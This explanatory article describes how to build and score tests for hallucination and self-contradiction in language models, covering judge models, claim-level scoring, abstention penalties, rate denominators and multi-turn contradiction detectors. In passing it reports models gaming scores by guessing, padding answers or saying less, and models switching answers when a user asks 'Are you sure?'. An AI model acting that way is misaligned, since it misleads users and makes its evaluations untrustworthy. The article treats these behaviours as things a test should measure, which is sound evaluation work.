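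The two kinds of item also differ in that a model may answer correctly about an obscure paper, whereas any substantive answer about an invented one is wrong. This difference affects the comparison of abstentions, since a model that can answer correctly need not abstain. It cannot explain why models hallucinated more on obscure items, because correct answers would lower that rate. Fan and colleagues note that what counts as obscure depends on each model's training data. Counting correct answers separately would show how much the models had learned about these papers. A knowledge screen would not suit this experiment because it would repeat the items' own questions.

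A more controlled version could start from real obscure papers and change a word or two in each title until no such paper exists. The test would ask the same question about each real title and its altered version, with questions about authors, years and DOIs divided evenly among the pairs. The two titles in each pair would be almost identical in length, field and style. A model might still confuse the altered title with the real one, so a wrong answer could describe the real paper instead of being invented. Scorers could identify many of these cases by checking whether the answer gives the real paper's authors.

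## Scoring answers with claims, sources and judge models

The test builder needs a rule for scoring each answer. For an ordering item, a short program can compare the model's list with the key. A fixed key also works for short factual questions if each has exactly one right answer. The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 such questions on subjects like law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

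Models can word even a short answer in many ways, so a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, often compares the answer with the answer key. In AA-Omniscience, the judge gives each answer one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

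An answer key is not enough when a response includes details the key doesn't cover. Asked who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951, a model might reply that President Truman did so with the support of his vice-president, Richard Nixon. The response passes because the key contains only Truman's name, although Truman's vice-president was Alben Barkley. In a long response, the key doesn't cover most of the text.

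### Scoring claim by claim

The usual method for scoring long answers is to split the text into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own, and check each one. For example, the sentence "The League of Nations began work in January 1920 with its headquarters in Vienna, and the United States never joined it" contains three claims, about the start date, the headquarters and US membership.

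The first step is to extract the claims. A sentence about the League of Nations might contain three: when the League began work, where it had its headquarters, and that the United States never joined. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the extractor replaces "it" with "the League of Nations". The extractor should also keep any hedge. If the model wrote that the headquarters were "perhaps in Vienna" and the extractor drops "perhaps", the answer will be scored as a confident error even though the model expressed doubt.

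The second step is to find evidence about each claim, in a document supplied with the question, in a database or through a web search. The third is to read enough of that evidence to see how it bears on the claim. The fourth is to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Here the evidence contradicts the headquarters claim, because the League was based in Geneva. A search that finds no evidence is harder to interpret, since the evidence may not exist or the search may have missed it.

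The last step is to combine the verdicts into a rate. One false claim in three gives 33%. If the extractor had separated the month from the year, the same sentence would have four claims and a rate of 25%, so two models' rates are comparable only if the same extractor processed both models' answers. The rate also depends on how the tester combines answers of different lengths. Suppose one answer has 4 false claims out of 40 and another has 2 out of 5. Pooling all 45 claims gives 13%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 25%.

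This procedure checks claims against sources, so it can miss a contradiction between two turns of a conversation unless the judge also compares the turns with each other.

### Search snippets and full texts

Most studies of long answers use a tool called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), according to Fan and colleagues. For each claim, a language model writes a search query and receives snippets, the short extracts that Google shows with its results. It repeats this five times, taking the earlier results into account, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

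SAFE works well for facts that an encyclopedia states in a sentence. But the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported. It can also accept a false claim when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

For HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the sources. The benchmark instructs models to cite a source for their factual claims, which gives the judge somewhere to start. It works as follows:

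- A language model extracts claims, each consisting of a reference and what the answer attributes to it.
- A planning model searches the web for up to five rounds, with five candidate sources per round, and stops when it has enough evidence.
- In each round, the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF in full.
- The program cuts the texts into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
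- A judge model decides separately whether the reference is real and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web searches.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. The judge records technical failures separately, so a broken download need not count against the model.

In one example, an answer cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark and said that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes because the paper exists, but the content fails because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A judge that only looked up the title would have missed the error.

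Because of the 1,500-word limit, some evidence can still be missing, as with snippets. To see how often the judge was right, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the roughly 120 claims in ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' consensus.

| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
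|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HALLUHARD's judge agreed with people most often on content, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But its lead over SAFE was 6.1 percentage points, or about seven claims, and its lead over the OpenAI model was three or four claims, so testing another ten answers could change the ranking. All the claims also came from one domain, research papers, where evidence is often deep inside a PDF and opening full texts should help most. The judge's advantage could be smaller for legal or medical questions.

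The sample is small because checking is slow. The students needed around ten hours, since they had to understand the papers first.

Agreement figures also don't show whether a judge's mistakes are too strict or too lenient. If a judge disagrees with people on 12% of claims and is too strict every time, the measured hallucination rate is 12 points too high. If half its mistakes are too strict and half too lenient, the mistakes cancel out and the rate is right. A tester who knows how often each kind of mistake occurs can correct the rate.

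### What two separate checks reveal

The separate checks show where web search helps. These are the failure rates on questions about research papers:

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

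With search, both models cited far fewer references that failed the check, but many of their claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that Claude cited encyclopedias more often while GPT cited research papers more often. This difference in sources probably explains part of the gap between 29.5% and 51.6%, because encyclopedia articles are easier to read and report correctly.

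The rates in the last column are barely higher than those in the content column because nearly every claim with a bad reference also failed on content. The combined rate therefore reflects almost entirely whether sources support claims, and on its own it doesn't show that search had nearly solved the problem of bad references.

A true statement fails if the cited paper doesn't support it, so GPT-5.2's rate of 52.6% doesn't mean that half of what it wrote was false. Under the working definition, the hallucination in such a case is the implied claim that the paper supports the statement, not the statement itself. The extractor takes only claims with a citation, so the rate excludes all others.

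For programming questions, Fan and colleagues score the whole response. A function may come from a package or be defined earlier in the response, so a judge that saw only the call might search the web, find nothing and wrongly report the function as invented. The judge therefore sees the full response and marks it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, function or argument. This makes long responses more likely to fail. If each function call has a 3% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a response with ten calls has a 26% chance of failing. HALLUHARD's headline figure averages this response-level rate with the claim-level rates from the other three domains, although they measure different things.

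### Checkers built for one kind of claim

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate automatic checker for each of nine domains, including programming, scientific attribution and summarisation. Each checker splits an answer into units suited to the domain and compares every unit with a high-quality source chosen in advance, whereas a general judge has to decide where to look for evidence and how to interpret it. Across about 150,000 answers from 14 models, even the best models made many errors, and in some domains up to 86% of the atomic facts were hallucinations.

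The advantage of a purpose-built checker is clearest with code. It can look up every imported package in an index of published packages. This takes little compute, gives the same result on every run and requires no interpretation. A general judge given an invented package name might search the web, find a forum post that mentions it and accept the package as real.

Ravichander and colleagues aimed for high precision, meaning that the errors a checker reports are usually real, but a checker can still miss others. For example, one that only looks up package names in an index won't catch a wrong description of a real package. Each new domain also needs a new source and a new program. A purpose-built checker therefore suits a test of one narrow category, while open-ended answers on mixed subjects still need a general judge.

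### How a model can lower its rate by saying less

Claim scoring can mislead because it rewards caution. Suppose a question about the League of Nations calls for ten facts. One model writes 20 claims, 16 of them correct, and covers eight of the facts. Another writes five safe claims, all correct, and covers three. Their hallucination rates are 20% and 0%, but most readers would learn more from the longer answer.

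A model can also lower its rate by padding. If the first model adds 20 obvious truths, such as that the League was an international organisation, its rate falls from 20% to 10% even though the text still contains the same four errors.

To keep models comparable, Fan and colleagues draw five claims at random from each response. This stops a few very long responses from dominating the total, but a model can still score better by saying less. Five claims drawn from the longer answer's 20 contain one error on average, so its expected error rate is still 20%, while the shorter answer's is still 0%.

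Recall, the share of the required facts that an answer includes, deals with the problem more directly. In the example, recall is 80% for the longer answer and 30% for the shorter one. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of claims that are correct, is 80 for the longer answer and 46 for the shorter one. But someone has to list the required facts for every question, which is difficult when a question has many good answers.

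Without such a list, the tester can at least report how many claims each model made. On HALLUHARD's legal questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning produced 1,267 claims for checking and hallucinated in 46.4% of them. At the highest reasoning setting, it produced 1,477 and hallucinated in 25.7%, so making fewer claims can't explain the lower rate.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

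Declining to answer is the most extreme way to say less, so abstention is hard for any scoring rule to handle. Kalai and colleagues criticised tests that reward guessing over abstaining in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and a short calculation shows why these tests do so.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even when p is 1 in 365, as for a guess at a stranger's birthday. A model that abstains when unsure will score lower on average than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

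A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only when p > L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays above this confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty for a given threshold t is L = t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) The penalty should depend on how much an error would harm the user. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry is dangerous.

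Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model grades replies from 1 to 10. The judge is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so even there a plausible invention may score higher than an honest refusal.

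The mathematics shows which strategy earns the most points, but not that benchmark scores made today's models guess. The scores could have had that effect only if developers tuned their models towards them. This is plausible, since companies publish these scores with each new model, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it. There is better evidence that models respond to such rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested training several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

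### Telling the model how it will be scored

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the question. They tested this on two OpenAI models with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Condition | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
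|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| No scoring rule stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told that errors carry no penalty | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told that errors carry no penalty | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its earlier abstentions were also justified. Under the open rubric it answered about 62% more of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers added to its accuracy.

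They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four larger models. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With no rule stated, this lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 36%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its average score on the same answers rose from 0.02 to 0.21. The method removed many errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

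With the rule stated in the question, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers. The improvement at zero therefore shows that a second attempt helps, but it provides little evidence about abstention.

The models did not adjust enough to high stakes. They mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

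Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a drawback, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains well under a stated rule may still guess in ordinary use. Similarly, PRISM probably made models look more cautious than they are by telling them they could reply "NO_INFO". A test of everyday behaviour should include questions with no rule, and comparing results with and without the rule shows how much the instruction matters.

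Hedged guesses also need a rule. In AA-Omniscience, "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer, so "I'm not sure, perhaps 28.0" would probably count as incorrect. Kim and colleagues would count the same reply as expressed uncertainty. It is safest to record hedged answers separately and mark each one right or wrong, so that readers can apply either rule.

### Choosing the denominator

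Two tests can agree on every label and still report very different hallucination rates, because they divide by different totals. AA-Omniscience shows how large the effect can be. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

- accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly;
- the hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, which includes partial answers and abstentions;
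- the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%. The hallucination rate is a percentage of the questions the model doesn't get right, not of all questions, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 684 right, which leaves 316. It answers 70% of those 316 wrongly, which is 221 questions, or about 22% of the total.

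The table compares this imaginary model with three real ones. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from the original version of the benchmark, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from v1.1. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not correct | Wrong, of answers marked correct or wrong |
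|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 68.4% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

The imaginary model and Claude 4.5 Haiku give wrong answers to the same share of questions, yet their official hallucination rates are 70% and 26%. Haiku abstains on most of the questions it can't answer correctly, but when it answers, it is wrong more often than right. The imaginary model's answers are wrong about a quarter of the time.

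Each denominator suits a different purpose. Dividing by all questions shows how often a model will mislead its user. Dividing by the answers given, roughly as HalluLens does, shows how far to trust an answer the model has given. Artificial Analysis' rate describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, so it suits a study of abstention.

Even specialists confuse the denominators used for hallucination rates. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total. The right denominator is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and 88% of that is about 40% of all questions. This fits the article's reported net score of 13.

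The hallucination rate can fall only slightly even when a model gives far fewer wrong answers, because the denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. In August 2026, before v1.1, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with an accuracy of 65% and a score of 43, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 63%. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about half as many wrong answers, but its rate is about 57%. The comparison is inexact because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, though removing them lowered most models' scores.

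The rate can even rise when a model improves. A model that gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, has a rate of 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it then answers one of those nine correctly, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, though the model makes no new errors.

This affects rankings too. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model in the example gets 10.04 index points from these two measures before it learns the extra answer and 10.00 afterwards.

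A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. In August the lowest rate on the list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model whose accuracy was far below the best. The net score limits this advantage because refusing everything earns 0. But Jackson and colleagues note that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested when the benchmark came out. The best models now score far above 0.

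The net score subtracts 1 point per error, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. This penalty may be too lenient for medical questions and too strict for brainstorming. If a test builder publishes the number of correct, partially correct, wrong and unanswered items for each model, readers can calculate all the rates above and apply their own penalty. The test builder should also publish the name and version of the judge model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its checks to a newer judge in August, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

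## Testing whether a model contradicts itself in a conversation

A model can write in its first reply that two sisters founded a brewery and in its fifth that a father and son did. Checking each claim against sources can miss this conflict. A test for self-contradiction therefore needs conversations with several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it) and a way to compare the model's claims across turns.

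### Four failures that people call inconsistency

| Failure | Example | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| The model contradicts its own earlier claim | two sisters founded the brewery; later, a father and son did | two of the model's replies |
| The model contradicts the user | the user says the brewery closed in 1931; the model later writes that it is still open | a reply and an earlier user message |
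| The model drops a standing instruction | the user wants metric units throughout; the model later gives miles | a reply and the instruction |
| The model changes its answer without new evidence | the user asks "Are you sure?" and the model switches from 1896 to 1891 | its answers with and without the challenge |

This test covers only contradictions between the model's own claims. It doesn't count contradicting the user, which can be right because users make mistakes, or breaking an instruction, which a reply can do without making a false claim.

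When a model changes its answer after "Are you sure?", the transcript shows an apparent self-contradiction but not its cause. The model may have given in to the user, or it may be so unsure that it would have given a different answer the second time anyway. To find out which, the tester needs two versions of the conversation that differ only in the challenge. The tester also needs an answer key to tell a useful correction from a new error. This experiment is closer to testing how errors spread through a conversation than to testing for self-contradiction.

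### Where the conversations come from

| Method | How it works | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted turns | the tester writes every user message in advance and the tested model replies | every model gets the same questions, the same distance apart | the messages can't react to a reply, so the conversation may stop making sense |
| User model | a language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions | the conversation reacts to the replies and can run for a long time | each tested model gets different questions |
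| Two models talking | two models converse and people label the errors | the errors arise without anyone asking for them | labelling is slow, and a model is an odd sort of user |
| Planted contradictions | a generator writes a conversation with a contradiction in a known turn | the tester knows exactly what a detector should find | the result says nothing about how often models contradict themselves |

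*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early dataset of conversations between two models. Two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4 discussed a set topic. In conversations about facts and practical tasks, one copy played the user. People rewrote any of its lines that did not sound human, and the models then regenerated the replies. This produced 1,103 conversations, averaging about seven rounds. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of them and agreed closely on the labels (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

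That rate describes models that are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. The errors occurred naturally, but the results don't show how many were self-contradictions, because the label "incoherence" also covers conflicts with the user's input and with the context. The replies also averaged only 13 words, which leaves less room for contradiction than a modern chatbot's answers do.

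*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that judge conversations rather than models that hold them. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same documents, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation in each pair. The researchers used planted flaws instead of natural errors to gain more control. Self-contradiction and forgetting an instruction are two of the seven types of flaw. GPT-5.5 also varied the user's behaviour in seven ways, making some users sceptical, for example, and others misinformed.

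In a conversation with a planted self-contradiction, a later reply undermines an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim. In the matching control conversation, the assistant keeps its qualifiers consistent and says so whenever it changes its position. The control helps identify detectors that wrongly flag every change of position as a contradiction.

A verifier model then checked that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn and that the documents supported every other claim. Of 132 self-contradiction pairs, 96 passed these checks. Later filters left 88, partly by removing pairs that people had marked as unclear and the pairs that judges found hardest. Tang and colleagues removed the hardest pairs because wrong labels were concentrated among them, but this may also have removed some of the subtlest contradictions.

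A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. This prevents a judge from scoring well by preferring the right conversation for the wrong reason. But the scores also depend on which model writes the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on conversations it had written, and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third with the same change. The model that plants the contradictions should not also be the judge.

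*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on conversations generated with a user model. A language model first writes a plan for the conversation, and a second step adds conflicting statements, updated facts and standing instructions. Two models then write the user's and assistant's messages. Separate questions at the end test how the model under evaluation handles each of these additions. Some of the conversations run to 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), far more than anyone could script by hand. Because the tested model only reads the finished conversation, it may detect a conflict there and still contradict itself in its own messages.

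A practical test can first use planted contradictions to measure how many the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm, then use scripted turns to measure how often the tested model contradicts itself. The script has to return to the same facts, because the model can't contradict itself about the brewery's founders if they never come up after turn 1. It could include a direct question about the founders at first and later a request for a short introduction to the brewery's history, which would normally name them.

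The tester should also ask the later question alone, in fresh conversations. Suppose the model names the sisters in 60% of these and the father and son in 40%. Two independent answers would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the model contradicts itself about this often within a conversation, its earlier reply has little effect on the later one. A much lower rate would suggest the model is using what it wrote before.

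### Keep a ledger, match the claims and test each pair

The detector starts with a ledger, a table with one row for each atomic claim the model makes. Each row needs the turn, the claim's subject, the date the claim applies to and the value given. If the ledger also includes the user's claims, it needs a column for the speaker, or the detector will count a contradiction between the model and the user as a self-contradiction.

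Suppose a user is writing the history of an invented family brewery. In turn 3 the user pastes in the company register, which gives 1896 as the founding year, and the model withdraws the date it gave earlier. In turn 5 the user asks for an introduction. The ledger ends up with nine claims:

| Turn | What the claim is about | Value | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | founding year | 1891 | withdrawn in turn 3 |
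| 1 | founders | two sisters | |
| 1 | staff in 1900 | 40 | |
| 2 | site | Mill Street | |
| 3 | founding year | 1896 | replaces 1891, citing the register |
| 4 | staff in 1910 | 65 | |
| 4 | site | Quay Road | |
| 5 | founding year | 1896 | |
| 5 | founders | a father and son | |

The nine claims in these turns form 31 pairs in which the two claims come from different turns. The next step keeps only pairs whose claims describe the same thing at the same time. Five remain: three about the founding year, one about the founders and one about the site. This excludes the staff figures because they describe different years.

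The detector then checks whether both claims in each pair can be true. The two sites are compatible, since a brewery can have more than one. The founding years in turns 3 and 5 agree. The other three pairs conflict, two over the founding year (1891 or 1896) and one over the founders.

Finally, the detector exempts legitimate revisions. It drops both conflicts about the year because the register justified the change from 1891 to 1896. Nothing in the conversation explains the change from sisters to a father and son, so that is the only real contradiction.

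The ledger must also record which value is current. If the introduction in turn 5 had gone back to 1891, it would have agreed with turn 1 but contradicted the correction in turn 3, and the detector would need to report the contradiction.

### Why matching matters

The five-turn example is small enough to check by hand, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With T turns and k claims in each, the number of pairs across turns is

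k² × T(T − 1) / 2.

A conversation of ten turns with five claims each has 45 pairs of turns. Each pair of turns has 25 pairs of claims to compare, for a total of 1,125. If the detector wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, a perfectly consistent conversation of this length will produce about 11 false contradictions. At the same rate, a conversation of 76 turns would have 71,250 pairs and more than 700 false contradictions.

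Matching removes most of these comparisons. If only 20 of the 1,125 pairs concern the same thing, the same 1% error rate produces 0.2 false contradictions per conversation, or one in every five conversations. The remaining pairs may be harder to judge than average because the two statements in each pair resemble each other, so the tester should measure the false-alarm rate on matched pairs rather than random ones.

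Matching can also miss real contradictions. A program that looks for identical wording might not connect "the founders" with "the people who set up the business". If matching finds 80% of the relevant pairs and the next step detects 90% of the contradictions among them, the detector catches 72% of all contradictions.

A model that keeps moving to new subjects will rarely contradict itself, so a low number of contradictions per conversation may only mean that the model seldom returned to a fact. Also reporting contradictions per matched pair accounts for this.

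### Deciding which revisions are legitimate

A change in the model's claim is legitimate if the user changed the fact or choice it was about, or if evidence for the new claim has appeared in the conversation since the model made the old one. A question such as "Are you sure?" is not evidence. If the model openly withdraws a claim but gives no reason, the tester can record that separately, since the user at least knows about the change. An unannounced change counts as a contradiction even if the new answer is correct.

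Few detectors deal with revisions explicitly. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) stores claims in a graph that links a subject to an object through a relation, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism", and labels each link with the conversation turn in which the claim was made. A language model extracts the claims, and fixed rules compare them. The program merges subjects whose names have very similar meanings and doesn't compare a statement with advice or a hypothetical. It records whether a property can have several values at once, like the brewery's sites, or only one, like its founding year. It then looks for negations, opposites, different numbers and other conflicts.

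Before making these comparisons, the program checks the user's message for a request to change something. In one example, a user replaces a coffee brand's slogan, "Morning Spark: Fueling your day", with "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The program sets the old slogan aside for that turn, so the new one doesn't count as a contradiction.

This filter covers revisions that the user requests, but not corrections that the model makes after reading a new document, as in turn 3 of the brewery example, unless the user's message happens to look like a request for a change. As Shil and Samui describe the procedure, the exemption also lasts only one turn. The old slogan then returns to the comparison, so a model that correctly repeats the new slogan could be penalized for contradicting the old one. Marking the old claim as withdrawn in the ledger avoids this.

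They tested the detector on six conversations, one for each mechanism they wanted to examine. Its average F1 score was 79.8, against 60.4 for GPT-4o reading the whole conversation. But six conversations written around the detector's own mechanisms are weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary ones. The published scores by category also do not include revisions.

One of the paper's worked examples also shows how easily harmless claims can be flagged. After two turns about breakfast and metabolism, the model mentions that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, yet it gets a coherence score of only 0.55 out of 1. Under the paper's rules, a turn should fail if it scores below 0.60, but the paper describes this one as passing.

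### Ledger or plain judge

A simpler detector is a judge model that reads the whole conversation and decides whether it contains a contradiction. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) compared this with its own method, which extracts the claims in each turn and checks them against a reference text and a store of earlier claims. The method labels each claim as verified, contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experiences) or an abstention.

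They tested it on 250 conversations in which a model-written turn contradicts an earlier one and 250 with no contradiction. The table gives F1 scores for five models, each used as the checker.

| Checker | Claims against the ledger | Claims against the conversation | Claims against both | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
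| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the conversation to the ledger raised F1 by between 9 and 61 points. A claim on its own often lacks the context a checker needs to match it with other claims. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the assistant's brother is in the city in one claim, and the assistant's brother is out of town in another. Both could be true if there are two brothers, and only the conversation shows that the claims are about the same one. The researchers added the conversation after seeing the ledger fail on this dataset and then tested the change on the same dataset, so the gain might be smaller on others.

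The ledger helped the weaker models most. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by about 23 points and GPT-5's by only one. GPT-5 did best as a plain judge, with an F1 of 89.1, compared with 86.1 when it used the ledger and conversation together. A strong judge may therefore not need a ledger to find contradictions, though a ledger still gives people a specific pair of claims to check. A tester who uses a plain judge can get much of this benefit by requiring it to quote both claims.

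Llama's F1 score of 67.0 as a plain judge is barely above the 66.7 that a judge would get by answering "yes" every time, since half of the conversations contain a contradiction. Llama answered "yes" almost every time, and its accuracy was only 53%.

Contradictions are probably rarer in real conversations than in this test set, where half the conversations contain one, so false alarms matter more. The published figures imply that GPT-5, used as a plain judge, caught 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean conversations. If 5 in 100 conversations contained a contradiction, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about eight, so roughly two in three alarms would be false. Someone would need to check the quoted claims before counting them as contradictions.

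VISTA's store keeps verified and out-of-scope claims but discards those that are contradicted or lack evidence. This makes sense when the store serves as evidence for later claims, but a ledger for detecting self-contradiction has to keep every claim the model makes, including false and unsupported ones. For example, if no document mentions the brewery's founders, VISTA would discard "two sisters" for lack of evidence and have nothing in the store to compare with "a father and son".

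### Contradictions that no single pair reveals

Some contradictions involve three or more claims. Suppose a model answers three questions about a meeting by saying that Ana arrived before Ben, Ben before Carl, and Carl before Ana. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot. A detector that only compares pairs would miss the contradiction.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, test for this with 390 case files. Each contains a set of facts and rules, followed by related questions. The model answers that a statement follows from the file, that the file rules it out, or that the answer is unknown. A program turns the answers into logical commitments, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together with the file. If P is the file and c₁, c₂ and so on are the commitments, the solver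 checks

P ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₜ

after each answer, where ∧ means "and". Three of their measures are useful here:

- Set consistency is the share of case files for which all the commitments can be true together.
- Contradiction density is the share of steps at which a consistent set becomes inconsistent.
- Revision cost is the number of commitments that have to change to make the set consistent again.

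In the example about the meeting, the set is inconsistent, the density is one in three and the revision cost is 1. Density can be misleading because adding commitments can't make an inconsistent set consistent again. A model that contradicts itself five times gets the same density as one that contradicts itself once, if the first contradiction comes at the same step and nothing repairs the set afterwards. Revision cost can distinguish the two models.

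These measures also combine two of the failures in the opening table. The formula includes the file, so one answer that conflicts with the user's facts makes the set inconsistent even if the model's answers agree with each other. Running the solver on only the answers and general rules, such as "if A is before B, then B is not before A", would isolate self-contradiction.

A model could get perfect consistency by always answering "unknown", because that answer commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues checked for this when they tested a way to repair contradictions. Set consistency rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while "unknown" stayed at 17% to 19% of the answers. The increase is partly expected, because the repair method uses a solver to enforce the same property that the score measures. The approach suits schedules, access rules and other material that translates cleanly into logic, but most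 conversations would lose some of their meaning in translation.

### Scoring the other failures separately

A model that rarely contradicts itself may still forget what the user wanted. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, examined failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring causes. They then wrote 209 Chinese test conversations of 12 to 76 turns, each aimed at one cause:

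- forgetting a constraint that the user mentioned early and only in passing;
- breaking some of many accumulated instructions;
- using an outdated value after several changes;
- choosing the wrong objects from a complicated description;
- acting before the agreed conditions are met;
- misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to.

In turn 2 of one conversation, the user mentions cat hair all over the couch. In turn 45, after dozens of unrelated messages, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies and roses. Lilies are deadly to cats. A model that recommends lilies hasn't contradicted anything it said earlier, so its reply would pass a self-contradiction test.

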